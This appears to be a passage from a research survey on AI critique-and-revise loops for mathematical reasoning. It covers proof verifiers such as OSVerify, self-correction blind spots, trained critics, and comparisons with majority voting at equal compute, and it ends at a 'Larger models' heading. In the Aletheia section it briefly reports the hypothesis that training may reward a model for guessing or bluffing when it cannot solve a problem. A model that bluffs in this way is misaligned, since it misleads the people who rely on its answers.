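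With the general prompt, more than four in five of the proofs the critic accepted were wrong, so a loop that stopped at its approval would usually have stopped too soon. The strict prompt tripled the precision, but with it the critic rejected most of the solutions to numerical problems that had the right answer. Some of those solutions may have relied on faulty reasoning, in which case the critic was right to reject them.

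Training made the choice of prompt matter much less. It also greatly improved the proof-grading prompt's precision on proofs, but that prompt's precision on final answers rose by only about two points, which is within the noise. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the model had mainly learned to notice faults of style, such as missing justifications, without getting much better at judging the mathematics.

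On a widely used collection of graded proofs, a rule based only on superficial cues was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 61.4% for GPT-4.1. The rule rejected every proof whose problem contained the word "triangle", accepted the remaining proofs if they contained a dashed divider, and rejected the rest. It worked because models often fail at geometry, and the strongest proof writers in the collection happened to use dashed dividers.

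A stronger model can still miss serious errors in a weaker model's work. GPT-5 accepted seven (about 15%) of 48 seriously flawed proofs that a weaker model had written for two very hard olympiad problems. Giving it a reference solution or taking the majority of five verdicts did not eliminate such mistakes. Even a low error rate is a problem when no candidate is correct, because every accepted proof is then wrong.

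### OSVerify: proposing errors and validating them

A stricter prompt usually increases precision but also causes more false alarms. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, October 2026) describes OSVerify, a system developed at Stanford University that is meant to improve this tradeoff by dividing the critic's work. It rests on the idea that discovering an error, which requires searching a whole proof for anything that might be wrong, is harder than confirming a suspected error, which requires examining one claim.

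The first agent, the proposer, reads the whole proof, then splits it into two parts and each part into two again, unless a part is too simple to divide. This gives up to seven pieces, counting the whole proof. The proposer lists possible errors in each piece, using the full problem and proof as context. It is meant to miss as few errors as possible, so many of those it lists will turn out not to be errors.

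The second agent, the validator, receives the problem, the proof and one proposed error. It decides whether the error is unreal, minor or substantial, and it does this 16 times for each proposal. The proof's score is the highest share of "substantial" verdicts that any one proposal receives:

score(x, y) = max over e of P(substantial | x, y, e)

Here x is the problem, y the proof and e a proposed error. The system rejects the proof if the score reaches a set threshold. It takes the maximum because a single fatal error invalidates a proof.

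Nie and colleagues tested the method on three collections of solutions. Putnam100 has 58 flawed and 50 valid solutions to problems from an American university competition. Hard2Verify has 163 flawed and 37 valid solutions to competition problems, and FirstProof-Eval has 59 flawed and 35 valid solutions to problems from mathematicians' own research. The verifiers saw no reference solutions and used no formal proof checker. The researchers chose fairly weak models to imitate a situation in which the problems are too hard for the verifier.

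They compared OSVerify with a single verdict on the whole proof and with a vote over 16 such verdicts. The vote was not a simple majority, since they set the number of rejections it required to suit each limit on false alarms. The table shows the share of flawed proofs that each method rejected while raising false alarms on no more than 5% of the valid ones:

| Model and method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
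|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, single verdict | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, 16 votes | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify with trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5 mini, single verdict | 0% | 66.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini, 16 votes | 58.1% | 82.9% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, OSVerify | 82.9% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

A zero means that the single verdict raised too many false alarms, so the only way to stay within the limit was to accept every proof. The verdict may still have caught some errors.

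OSVerify beat voting in every comparison, though by less than three points for GPT-5 mini on Hard2Verify. Extra votes did not close the gap. With gpt-oss-120b on Putnam100, the rejection rate stayed at about 40% when the number of votes rose from 16 to 64. At roughly 128,000 tokens per proof, and with each method at its best settings, voting rejected 41.4% of the flawed Putnam100 proofs, OSVerify 86.2%, and OSVerify with a trained validator 94.8%. That is a lot of text for checking one solution, but OSVerify's advantage evidently doesn't come from using more tokens.

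The false-alarm limit is less reliable than the table suggests. With 35 or 37 valid proofs, a 5% limit allows only one false alarm, and the researchers chose the thresholds on the same proofs they used for the test. They therefore ran a further check with gpt-oss-120b, setting the thresholds on 100 other valid Putnam solutions. OSVerify then rejected 45 of the 58 flawed proofs and 2 of the 50 valid ones. Voting could meet the same limit only by accepting every proof. When the researchers allowed 10% false alarms, OSVerify rejected 47 flawed proofs and voting rejected 17.

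Another weakness of Putnam100 is that its valid proofs are official solutions and its flawed ones came from language models, so a verifier could score higher by recognizing the style. Voting could benefit in the same way, so this affects the comparison between methods less than the absolute scores. The trained validator may have benefited more, because its training data included official Putnam solutions. Its much smaller gain on FirstProof-Eval, which was not in the training data, is probably a better measure of how much training helps.

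The researchers also used FirstProof-Eval to test whether confirming an error is easier than discovering one. When gpt-oss-120b judged whole proofs, it gave a flawed proof a higher rejection score than a valid one in about 68% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. When it judged proposed errors, it scored a substantial error above a spurious or minor one in about 90% of pairs. These results support the claim, but the comparison is not exact because people labelled the proofs, while another model, GPT-6 Astra, labelled the proposed errors. Some of the spurious proposals may also have been easy to dismiss.

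Critique loops would benefit from a second check between the critic and the reviser. Tyen and colleagues found that searching more for errors produced more false alarms, and a validator can filter those out before the reviser acts on them and damages a good draft. OSVerify doesn't revise anything, so it has no repair rate, but Rethlas, an agent that writes and revises proofs, can use it as its critic.

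### Errors that other AI reviews missed

Research papers are a harder test than competition solutions. In 2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested six models on 83 cases of real errors in scientific manuscripts and judged the models largely unreliable at spotting the errors. The models' stated confidence was only weakly related to whether they found the error.

Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI, this time with a frontier model. In every preprint, it found a nontrivial mistake that OpenAI's internal model had overlooked, and human experts confirmed these mistakes. The main conclusions of all 11 papers held after the mistakes were corrected.

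Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, identifies the model as GPT-6 Astra and describes two further cases. Liu is a Stanford mathematician and one of OSVerify's developers. In one case, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture by the mathematician Joel Kamnitzer, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that invalidated the proof.

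The other case concerned the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 50 years. Liu and two co-authors had an early draft of a proof, written with AI help. Codex (running GPT-6 Astra), Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 checked the draft in twelve separate rounds and found no errors. OSVerify found an error and suggested fixes for the three places it affected. It ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model than GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that the procedure made the difference.

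The developers chose these cases themselves, and in the last one Liu had helped write both the verifier and the proof. Neither Nie and colleagues nor Liu gives a false-alarm rate for the reviews. A mathematician may think it worthwhile to sort through twenty unfounded objections to find one real error, but a model that revises a correct proof in response to all twenty could easily ruin it.

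## Does it matter that the critic is separate?

A critic can miss an error because it has just read the reasoning behind it, because it tends to make the same mistake itself, or because it is bad at finding errors in general. Separating the critic from the generator might help with all three problems, but it can mean several things:

| Critic | What it normally sees | Weights | What the separation could change |
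|---|---|---|---|
| A critic prompt in the same conversation | The problem, the draft and the text that led to it | The generator's | Only the instructions |
| The same model in a fresh context | The problem and the draft | The generator's | Anchoring on the draft's reasoning |
| A different model | The problem and the draft | Another model's | Shared blind spots |
| A model trained to criticize | Depends on the design | Trained for the role | Skill at judging and explaining |

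Anchoring here means that earlier text biases a later judgment toward what it says. A shared blind spot is an error that the critic accepts because its own weights make the same error likely. Designers can also combine these arrangements.

### The model's own error or someone else's

*Self-Correction Bench* measures how much an error's location affects whether a model corrects it. It puts the same wrong statement either in the model's own reply, which the model then continues, or in the user's message, which the model answers. In the simplest example, the model objects when the user says that 1 + 1 is 3, but ends its reply without comment when the statement is in its own text.

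The paper defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the share of its accuracy that it loses when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a model that falls from 80% to 20% has a blind spot of 75%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, on questions ranging from trivial sums to competition problems with errors taken from real model solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%, while reasoning models had a small one or none.

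These figures probably overstate what a fresh context would add to a critique loop. A loop prompts the model to check its reply even when the critic works in the same conversation, but the experiment included no such prompt, so the model could stop without checking. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without a fresh context, so the models could often correct the error once prompted to continue.

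The effect was also much smaller for mistakes the models had really made. When the experiment presented these mistakes as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They missed the rest, perhaps because they did not know the right answer.

A model can still judge its own work too favorably when explicitly asked for a verdict. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rated a working program fix above a faulty one in about 99% of pairs when judging in a fresh context, but in only 89% to 92% when judging in the conversation that had produced the fixes. Giving reasoning models more tokens to think did not consistently reduce the bias.

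*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared sessions on a task closer to ordinary editing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts. Five errors were deliberately added to each, and the same model then reviewed them under four conditions. The table's last column, F1, combines the two columns before it.

| Review | Errors found | Findings that matched a real error | F1 |
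|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| New session, with the original instructions | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| New session, text only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |

Song first reported that the text-only review beat all the others. In a later version, Song excluded one of the three runs with a single review in the same session, because 92% of its recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Without that run, the text-only review's advantage was statistically significant only over a second review in the same session.

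A critic in a critique loop normally sees the problem, so the closest match is the new session with the original instructions. That condition did worse than a single review in the original session, although the difference may be noise. The deliberate errors may also have hidden the benefit of a fresh context. The model had not reasoned its way to them, so the original conversation presumably contained little reasoning that supported them.

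### Aletheia: one base model in three roles

Google DeepMind built a separate checking step into Aletheia, the mathematics agent described in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026). Aletheia runs a critique loop in ordinary mathematical prose until a verifier approves a solution or the attempts reach a preset limit. If they reach the limit, Aletheia can report that it found no solution. The verifier and the other roles may each involve several calls, but all the calls go to the same Gemini base model.

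The design follows from an observation. A reasoning model could recognize flaws it had overlooked while writing if the developers separated its final output from its thinking trace and added suitable prompts. Feng and colleagues offer two hypotheses about why:

- Training may reward a model for guessing or bluffing when it cannot solve a problem.
- A long thinking trace may act as misleading support. A wrong solution that would look improbable beside the problem alone can look probable after thousands of tokens that argue for it.

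The first hypothesis is about what the generator has learned to do, and the second is about anchoring. Giving the verifier the thinking trace would help distinguish them, since a misleading trace should make its verdicts worse. Feng and colleagues leave the mechanism open. The observation does not isolate the effect of hiding the trace, because the prompts changed along with the context.

Human experts graded Aletheia on 30 proof problems about as hard as those in the International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 93% overall without tools. It returned no solution to one problem and scored 96% on the other 29. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60%, and more than 82% of those answers were correct, so it solved about half of the exercises at most.

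Feng and colleagues compared Aletheia with Gemini Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. With the same base model, Aletheia beat it on both sets at every amount of computing they tested. But they could not hold Aletheia's computing fixed, because the length of a run depends on the problem. The comparison also covers the whole design, including revision and the option of not answering, so it does not show how much the separate verifier contributed.

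They also gave Deep Think 13 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that Aletheia had solved. Deep Think solved 8 of them, using about twice as much computing. The comparison is biased in favor of the loop because the researchers chose problems Aletheia had solved, which guaranteed it a perfect score. A fair test would also include problems that Deep Think solved and Aletheia did not. The same selection problem affects their test on the prompts behind five research papers to which Aletheia had contributed. Deep Think matched Aletheia's help on three, using about the same amount of computing.

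The 13 problems came from a larger trial in which the verifier passed many flawed answers. In December 2025, Aletheia attempted 700 Erdős problems listed as open and returned 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians could grade 200 of them and found that 137, or 68.5%, were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but interpreted the problem in a way Erdős had not intended, which left 13.

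The base model in that trial was weaker than the one behind the 93% score, and most of the problems were too hard for it, which makes any verifier look bad. If about 640 of the 700 final candidates were wrong, a verifier that accepted only a fifth of the wrong ones would still pass 128.

Aletheia did better on FirstProof, ten research-level problems that mathematicians released in February 2026. Two runs with different base models answered the same six problems and returned nothing for the other four. Most of the expert graders judged 9 of the 12 answers correct, and each of the six problems had a correct answer from at least one run. The verifier therefore approved three faulty answers, but the system also declined to answer when it had no good answer. Feng and colleagues suspect that many mathematicians would accept fewer answers if they were more reliable, since checking takes time.

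### Shared blind spots

When a model critiques its own work in a fresh context, it no longer sees the reasoning that produced the work, but its weights are the same. *QED* (2026), which describes another system for writing proofs, reports that a model called separately to check its own proofs often missed subtle flaws.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with six small models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without being told which model had written them. Some models accept almost any answer, and some write especially convincing errors, so the researchers adjusted for both.

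Every model was still more likely to accept its own errors than comparable errors from other models, with odds of acceptance between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high. At those ratios, a model that accepted half of another model's errors would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

Hiding both the answer and its author did not solve the problem. When the models answered again without seeing their wrong answer, 79.0% of the new answers repeated the error or were compatible with it. Jin and colleagues also ran a five-turn loop in which the verifier's feedback guided the next answer. Across the five sets of questions, between 66.9% and 96.0% of initially wrong answers ended up wrong but approved, and at most 5.9% became right.

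The same model did better when given a more specific task. In MirageCheck, the model answers again without seeing the first answer, then identifies a visible detail on which the two answers disagree. It examines the image for that detail with both answers hidden, then decides which answer the observation supports. This reduced false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only hid the answer. Bohnet and colleagues found something similar in Blocksworld, where detailed instructions for checking each move made self-critique useful. Some blind spots evidently depend on how the model checks as well as on what it has learned. However, questions about medical images rely heavily on perception, so the size of these effects may not carry over to written reasoning or to larger models.

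A different model may miss different errors. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, Sudoku and general knowledge. Each verifier reasoned about a problem and a proposed answer, then accepted or rejected the answer. The study compared models judging their own answers, answers from others in the same family (such as larger and smaller versions of Qwen3), and answers from a different family.

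They measured the benefit as

gain = precision − solver's accuracy

If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers a verifier accepts are right, the gain is the difference, 15 points. A system's improvement would approach this gain if it drew new answers until the verifier accepted one. In trials with up to ten attempts, this formula predicted the actual improvements well.

Gains from verification were largest when the solver and verifier came from different model families, smaller when they came from the same family, and smallest when a model judged its own answers. The more closely the solver's solutions resembled the verifier's, the more often the verifier accepted wrong answers. Reasoning training made models better at judging other families' answers but worse at judging their own. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have already checked their work by the time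 they answer. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These results support the view that self-critique adds less after a long chain of thought, and suggest that an outside critic can still help.

Part of the advantage of using a verifier from a different model family may come from differences in strength. A strong verifier paired with other families will often judge weaker solvers, whose mistakes leave more room for improvement and may be easier to spot. Better evidence for shared blind spots is that verifiers accept more wrong solutions when those solutions resemble their own, though weaker solvers probably also write solutions that are less similar to the verifier's.

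The experiment did not involve written critiques or revisions either, so it provides little evidence on whether a different model gives more useful advice. Using a reviewer from another model family also doesn't guarantee that errors will be caught. In the work on the Manin constant conjecture, reviewers from both OpenAI and Anthropic missed the error that OSVerify later found.

### Training a critic

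Giving the critic a new context or using a different model family helps little if the critic lacks skill. According to *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), models with stronger general reasoning are not necessarily better at checking proofs. The best model it tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, correctly rejected and explained only 55.8% of the flawed proofs. Another, gpt-oss-120b, did so for 32.0%, although it handled more than 95% of the valid proofs correctly.

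In these scores, a rejection counted as correct only if the critic's explanation agreed with experts' notes on the error. Scoring the verdict alone would have raised the average for flawed proofs by 12.3 points. The stricter measure suits a critique loop better, because a correct rejection with the wrong explanation can send the reviser to a part of the proof that was fine.

Researchers have trained separate critics since the early days of critique loops. REFINER, from 2023, paired a model that wrote reasoning steps with a critic trained to give structured feedback on errors in those steps. In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT to find bugs in code, using bugs that people inserted and ratings that people gave its critiques. CriticGPT was mainly meant to help human reviewers, so a critique could be useful even if it didn't lead a model to a correct revision.

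Xi and colleagues' Critique-RL trains a critic for revision and leaves the weights of the generator, which they call the actor, unchanged.

Two reward schemes scored the critic on the actor's answers alone. The first rewarded the critic for every correct revised answer, and the critic became too cautious and tended to leave drafts as they were. The second gave a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and 0.2 for keeping a right one, which made the critic too aggressive. It helped the actor repair more wrong answers but did not do enough to stop the actor from making right ones wrong. In both cases, the critic got better at judging either right drafts or wrong drafts and worse at judging the other kind.

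Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward only for judging the draft correctly:

r_judge = 1 if the critic's verdict matches the answer key, and 0 otherwise

In the second, it also earns a reward when the revision is right:

r = r_revision + β · r_judge

Here r_revision is 1 for a correct revised answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is a positive weight. A penalty keeps the critic close to its first-stage version so that it keeps its ability to judge answers while learning to give advice. The answer key is available during training but not during testing.

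To find out whether a separate critic was worth the trouble, they also trained the actor alone, once on single answers and once with SCoRe, which teaches one model to revise its own work. All the versions started from Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows accuracy on the MATH competition problems and how often the system judged the first answer correctly:

| System | Final accuracy | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|
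| Actor without a critic | 45.7% | None made |
| Actor trained on single answers | 49.8% | None made |
| Actor trained with SCoRe | 56.5% | 72.5% |
| Critic fine-tuned on examples | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| Critic trained with Critique-RL | 58.4% | 85.2% |

Critique-RL beat training on single answers by 8.6 points, though it used three calls per problem instead of one. A vote over 12 answers from the actor trained on single answers reached 56.8%, so the extra calls alone don't seem to explain the difference. Critique-RL's lead over SCoRe was only 1.9 points, so most of the benefit may come from training a system to revise, whether or not the critic has its own weights. But the actor that worked with the trained critic had received no reinforcement learning, and training both might have produced a larger gain.

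The critic started from the same base model as the actor and read all of the actor's reasoning. Its success shows that a critic can help a lot through skill alone, without a different base model or a fresh context.

A trained critic can also work with other actors, but it helped strong ones less. On a set of MATH problems, it raised the accuracy of the much larger Qwen2.5-72B from 79.1% to 80.3%, and that of a small reasoning model from 84.6% to 86.6%. On TheoremQA, which has science and mathematics questions not covered in training, the reasoning model's accuracy rose from 21.6% to 30.4%. But the critic trained only on examples raised it to 29.8%, so reinforcement learning contributed little to that gain.

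A separate critic can also teach the generator to judge itself. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports that its proof generator, when asked to write and assess a proof in one response, tended to call the proof correct even where a separately trained verifier easily found flaws. Training then used the verifier to reward both the quality of the proof and the accuracy of the self-assessment, so the generator could earn credit for correctly identifying its own proof as faulty.

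### When the generator gives in to wrong criticism

A separate critic that has not seen the generator's reasoning risks objecting to a step that the reasoning justified. The reviser then has to decide whether to defend a correct draft. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains models to make that decision.

A model answers a science question, receives a short challenge and answers again. Each challenge is a template expressing disagreement, a neutral request for verification, or support. The templates contain no information about the question and are used whether or not the answer is right, so the model cannot rely on their tone.

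Even a large model, Qwen3-max, changed right answers to wrong ones on 7.0% of a set of biology questions, more than an eighth of those it had answered correctly. It changed wrong answers to right ones on only 4.7% of the set.

ReCrit's reward depends on both answers:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
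| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

A reward based only on the second answer would ignore whether the first was right. Here, a model loses 1.6 points of reward by abandoning a right first answer. The small penalty for staying wrong encourages another attempt. When Xu and colleagues made that penalty four times as large, the models corrected fewer answers and abandoned more right ones.

The parts of the method were added one at a time to Qwen3.5-9B. The next table shows averages over sets of chemistry, biology and earth science questions. The last two columns are shares of all questions.

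| Version | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.3% | 45.4% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Reward for the second answer only | 44.9% | 45.0% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| Reward for the change between answers | 45.9% | 50.1% | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| With the reward values above | 46.1% | 51.2% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| With more weight on the second answer | 46.6% | 53.0% | 8.1% | 1.7% |
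| With a model that picks the final answer | 46.6% | 55.6% | 13.5% | 4.6% |

Up to the fifth row, the model's retention rate rose from about 94% to 96%, and its repair rate rose from about 5% to 15%. This is good evidence that training can teach a model to correct itself more often without also teaching it to give up correct answers.

The complete system is less convincing on that point. In its last step, another model of the same size reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and chooses a final answer. Accuracy rose again, but the share of right answers that became wrong nearly tripled, and retention fell to about 90%, below the original model's. The extra model seems partly to answer the question again, which corrects many wrong answers but also makes some right ones wrong.

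The template challenges are also an easier test than a real critique loop, because they pressure the model without giving it a reason to change its answer. A mistaken critic would usually explain what was supposedly wrong with a particular step. A model that has learned to ignore unsupported objections might still accept a detailed one.

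## Does the loop beat the same computing spent on more single passes?

Most papers on critique loops compare the revised answer with the first draft or with one chain of thought. But a loop makes more calls to the model than either, and extra calls can raise accuracy without any criticism. *Sample More, Reflect Less*, a July 2026 study by Iliya Mirzaei, tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a set of GSM8K problems. The model solved 70.1% of them with one chain of thought and 80.9% with a vote over 16. If a loop had raised the model's score to 76%, its critiques would have seemed to work, even though voting might have raised the score more with the same number of tokens.

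### How an equal-cost comparison works

A fairer test compares the loop with self-consistency when both use the same number of tokens. Self-consistency can use any number of chains, so it gives a curve of accuracy against tokens instead of a single score.

To build the curve, Mirzaei had the model write 16 independent chains for each question. For each of eight values of N between 1 and 16, a program drew N of the 16 chains at random, took the most common answer, and recorded whether it was right and how many tokens the N chains contained. It repeated this 200 times and averaged the results to get a point on the curve.

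The loop's cost c is the number of tokens it generates per question, including critiques and discarded drafts. It usually falls between two points on the curve, (c₁, a₁) and (c₂, a₂), where c₁ and c₂ are costs and a₁ and a₂ are accuracies. A straight line between them gives the accuracy of voting at cost c:

a(c) = a₁ + (a₂ − a₁) × (c − c₁) / (c₂ − c₁)

The loop is worth running only if its accuracy is above a(c), the accuracy voting reaches with the same amount of computing. On MATH-500, for example, Self-Refine with a 7B model generated 2,627 tokens per question, about as many as five chains of thought. Its accuracy was 66.7%, 6.3 points below the 73.0% that voting reaches with that many tokens.

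This method slightly favors the loop. The real curve flattens as N grows, so a straight line between two of its points runs a little below it. Counting only generated tokens also favors the loop, because it leaves out the drafts and critiques that the model has to reread in every round.

### Earlier tests with a fixed budget

Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, compared a wide range of methods given the same computing budget. They credit Olausson and colleagues (2023) with an earlier test of this kind on code. Each method could use up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question, and the test used 100 questions from each of five datasets. Self-consistency usually beat Reflexion and a debate among copies of the model, and on HotpotQA it roughly matched them.

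Reflexion beat voting by a wide margin when it used the answer key to check which attempts were right, though voting had no such help. When GPT-4 judged the attempts instead, Reflexion fell behind. GPT-4 was far too lenient, whereas on graph coloring it was too strict. On GSM8K it accepted 99.2% of right answers but rejected only 15.6% of wrong ones, so a loop that revised only the rejected answers could have fixed at most 15.6% of the errors. GPT-4 gave these verdicts without reasoning first, but in a small test, letting it reason raised its accuracy by less than a point.

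In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked instead how to divide a computing budget between revisions and new attempts. They trained a version of PaLM 2 to revise its answers to MATH problems, with up to four earlier attempts in the prompt. A sequence of N revisions narrowly beat N independent answers. Using the whole budget for revisions worked best on easy questions, while a mixture of revisions and new attempts worked best on harder ones. Choosing the mixture by difficulty matched or beat independent sampling with as little as a quarter of the computing, for example 64 answers instead of 256.

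That saving leaves out the computing used to estimate each question's difficulty, for which the researchers generated 2,048 answers per question. The model also turned about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones, because its training examples had contained only wrong answers to revise. The researchers therefore chose the best answer from the whole sequence, by voting or with a trained verifier, instead of taking the last one. Their model wrote no critiques, and they say they did not study critique and revision.

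### Thirty-six comparisons on small models

Mirzaei repeated Wang and colleagues' test and added confidence intervals. The study used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and 150 questions from each of GSM8K and MATH-500. Mirzaei tested seven methods on the two smaller models and four on the largest. Across both question sets, this gave 36 comparisons with voting using the same amount of computing.

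No method was significantly better than voting. Ten results were significantly worse, and in all ten the model had judged or rewritten its own work. The other 26 were inconclusive, since 150 questions are usually too few to detect a difference of less than about five points. The table shows the results for Self-Refine with three rounds:

| Model and questions | One chain | Self-Refine | Tokens, one chain | Tokens, Self-Refine | Voting at Self-Refine's cost | Self-Refine minus voting |
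|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 292 | 1,784 | 78.3% | −6.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 566 | 3,467 | 53.6% | −6.3 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 295 | 1,436 | 88.1% | −4.7 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 550 | 2,705 | 63.7% | −5.1 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 291 | 1,374 | 92.3% | −3.6 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 543 | 2,627 | 73.0% | −6.3 |

In five of the six settings, Self-Refine scored exactly the same as a single chain of thought, although its three rounds of critique and revision used five to six times as many tokens. Both ran at temperature zero, so the single chain was in effect Self-Refine's first draft. Revision could have fixed as many answers as it spoiled, but it seems unlikely that this would happen exactly five times, so it probably left most answers unchanged. Self-Refine fell behind voting because voting improved on a single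 chain, not because revision did much damage.

Reflexion's results were misleading for a different reason. In this version, the model judges its own answer and tries again only if it thinks the answer is wrong. The 1.5B model approved all 300 of its answers, so it never tried again. It produced only one chain of thought and a short verdict for each question, and it compared well because this took few tokens. It scored 74.0% on GSM8K with 323 tokens, while voting with the same number of tokens would have scored 70.1%. Someone who looked only at the scores might have credited reflection with the difference.

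When Mirzaei forced the model to reflect and retry three times, it scored lower than voting in every setting. For the 7B model, the gap was 5.5 points on GSM8K and 10.1 points on MATH-500.

### Choosing an answer or counting votes

A loop and a vote differ in many ways, so their scores alone do not show whether the model's judgment is at fault. Mirzaei isolated the model's judgment with a method called Best-of-N, in which the model wrote eight solutions, read them all, and picked the one it judged most likely to be correct. A program also returned the most common answer among the same eight solutions.

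| Model and questions | Model picks | Program counts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | −8.0 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | −11.3 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | −5.3 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | −17.3 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | −2.0 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | −1.3 |

Counting was significantly better for the two smaller models. For the 7B model, the differences were small enough to be noise.

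On GSM8K, the gap between the model's pick and the majority vote narrowed with model size mainly because larger models agreed with the majority more often. The pick differed from the majority on 30 of the 150 questions at 1.5B, 17 at 3B and 8 at 7B. When they differed and one of them was right, the model was right at most a third of the time at every size, which suggests that larger models don't judge better and won't necessarily overtake the vote. The model would have to be right in more than half of these cases for picking to beat counting. That could happen with a much stronger model, and the 7B figures rest on very few cases.

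Only two results remain significant after a stricter correction for making 36 comparisons: Best-of-N with the 3B model and forced Reflexion with the 7B model, both on MATH-500. A limit of 1,024 tokens per response also cut off some long solutions. On the 109 MATH-500 questions that the 7B model finished under every method, Self-Refine's deficit shrank to 4.5 points and was no longer significant, while Best-of-N was 2.7 points ahead of voting with equal computing. These were probably the easier questions, so neither analysis is clearly the right one.

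The case against Self-Refine therefore depends more on the consistency of the six results than on any one of them. It also applies to a fairly weak critic, since the model was prompted to point out errors and to "be specific and brief", but was given no checking procedure like the one that made self-critique effective in Bohnet and colleagues' Blocksworld tests.

### Eight solutions refined four times

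*Refining Over Resampling*, published in August 2026, reports the opposite result. The model writes eight solutions and refines each in four rounds. In every round it continues or rewrites the solution, criticizes the result and corrects it. A vote over the eight refined answers then decides the final answer. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, this method scored 58.0% on MATH-500, compared with 29.4% for a vote over eight unrefined answers.

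The two methods used the same number of initial samples but not the same amount of computing. Voting took 8 calls. Refinement took

8 + (8 × 4 × 3) = 104

calls, because each of the eight solutions went through four rounds of three calls.

The paper accounts for computing differently, by dividing the gain in accuracy by the extra computing. The table shows averages over five sets of mathematics problems. A TFLOP is a trillion arithmetic operations.

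| Model | Vote over eight | With refinement | Extra TFLOPs per question | Points gained per 1,000 extra TFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.2% | 25.7% | 728 | 17.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 22.0% | 29.5% | 2,184 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.0% | 44.6% | 2,624 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 24.9% | 3,257 | 1.4 |

The last column is positive whenever refinement is more accurate, however much computing it uses. The paper acknowledges that this column does not show what voting would have gained from the same extra computing.

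For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the paper's figures imply that refinement used roughly 34 times as much compute as the eight-chain vote it was compared with. Refinement used 747.5 TFLOPs more than a single chain and 728.4 more than eight, so the seven additional chains used about 19 TFLOPs, or 2.7 each. Refinement therefore used about 750 TFLOPs in total, enough for more than 270 chains.

More votes might not have closed the gap on MATH-500, though, since going from one chain to eight raised the score only from 26.2% to 29.4%. Refinement seems to have produced gains that voting alone could not. Removing the critique step lowered the score by only 2.4 points, to 55.6%, so rewriting and voting accounted for about 26 points of the 28.6-point gap.

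A low starting point may explain much of the rest. Mirzaei's 1.5B model, also from the Qwen2.5 family, got 47.3% of its MATH-500 sample right with one chain and 58.0% by taking the most common of eight answers. Mirzaei used the version tuned to follow instructions, while *Refining Over Resampling* may have used the base version. A model without that tuning can solve a problem but fail to put the answer in the form a grading program expects. Rewriting could fix the form without improving the mathematics, although the paper does not test this explanation.

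The results on the smaller question sets are weak evidence either way. Each edition of the AIME has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. On the 2024 edition, Qwen2.5-1.5B's improvement from 3.33% to 6.67% means it solved two problems instead of one.

### Larger models

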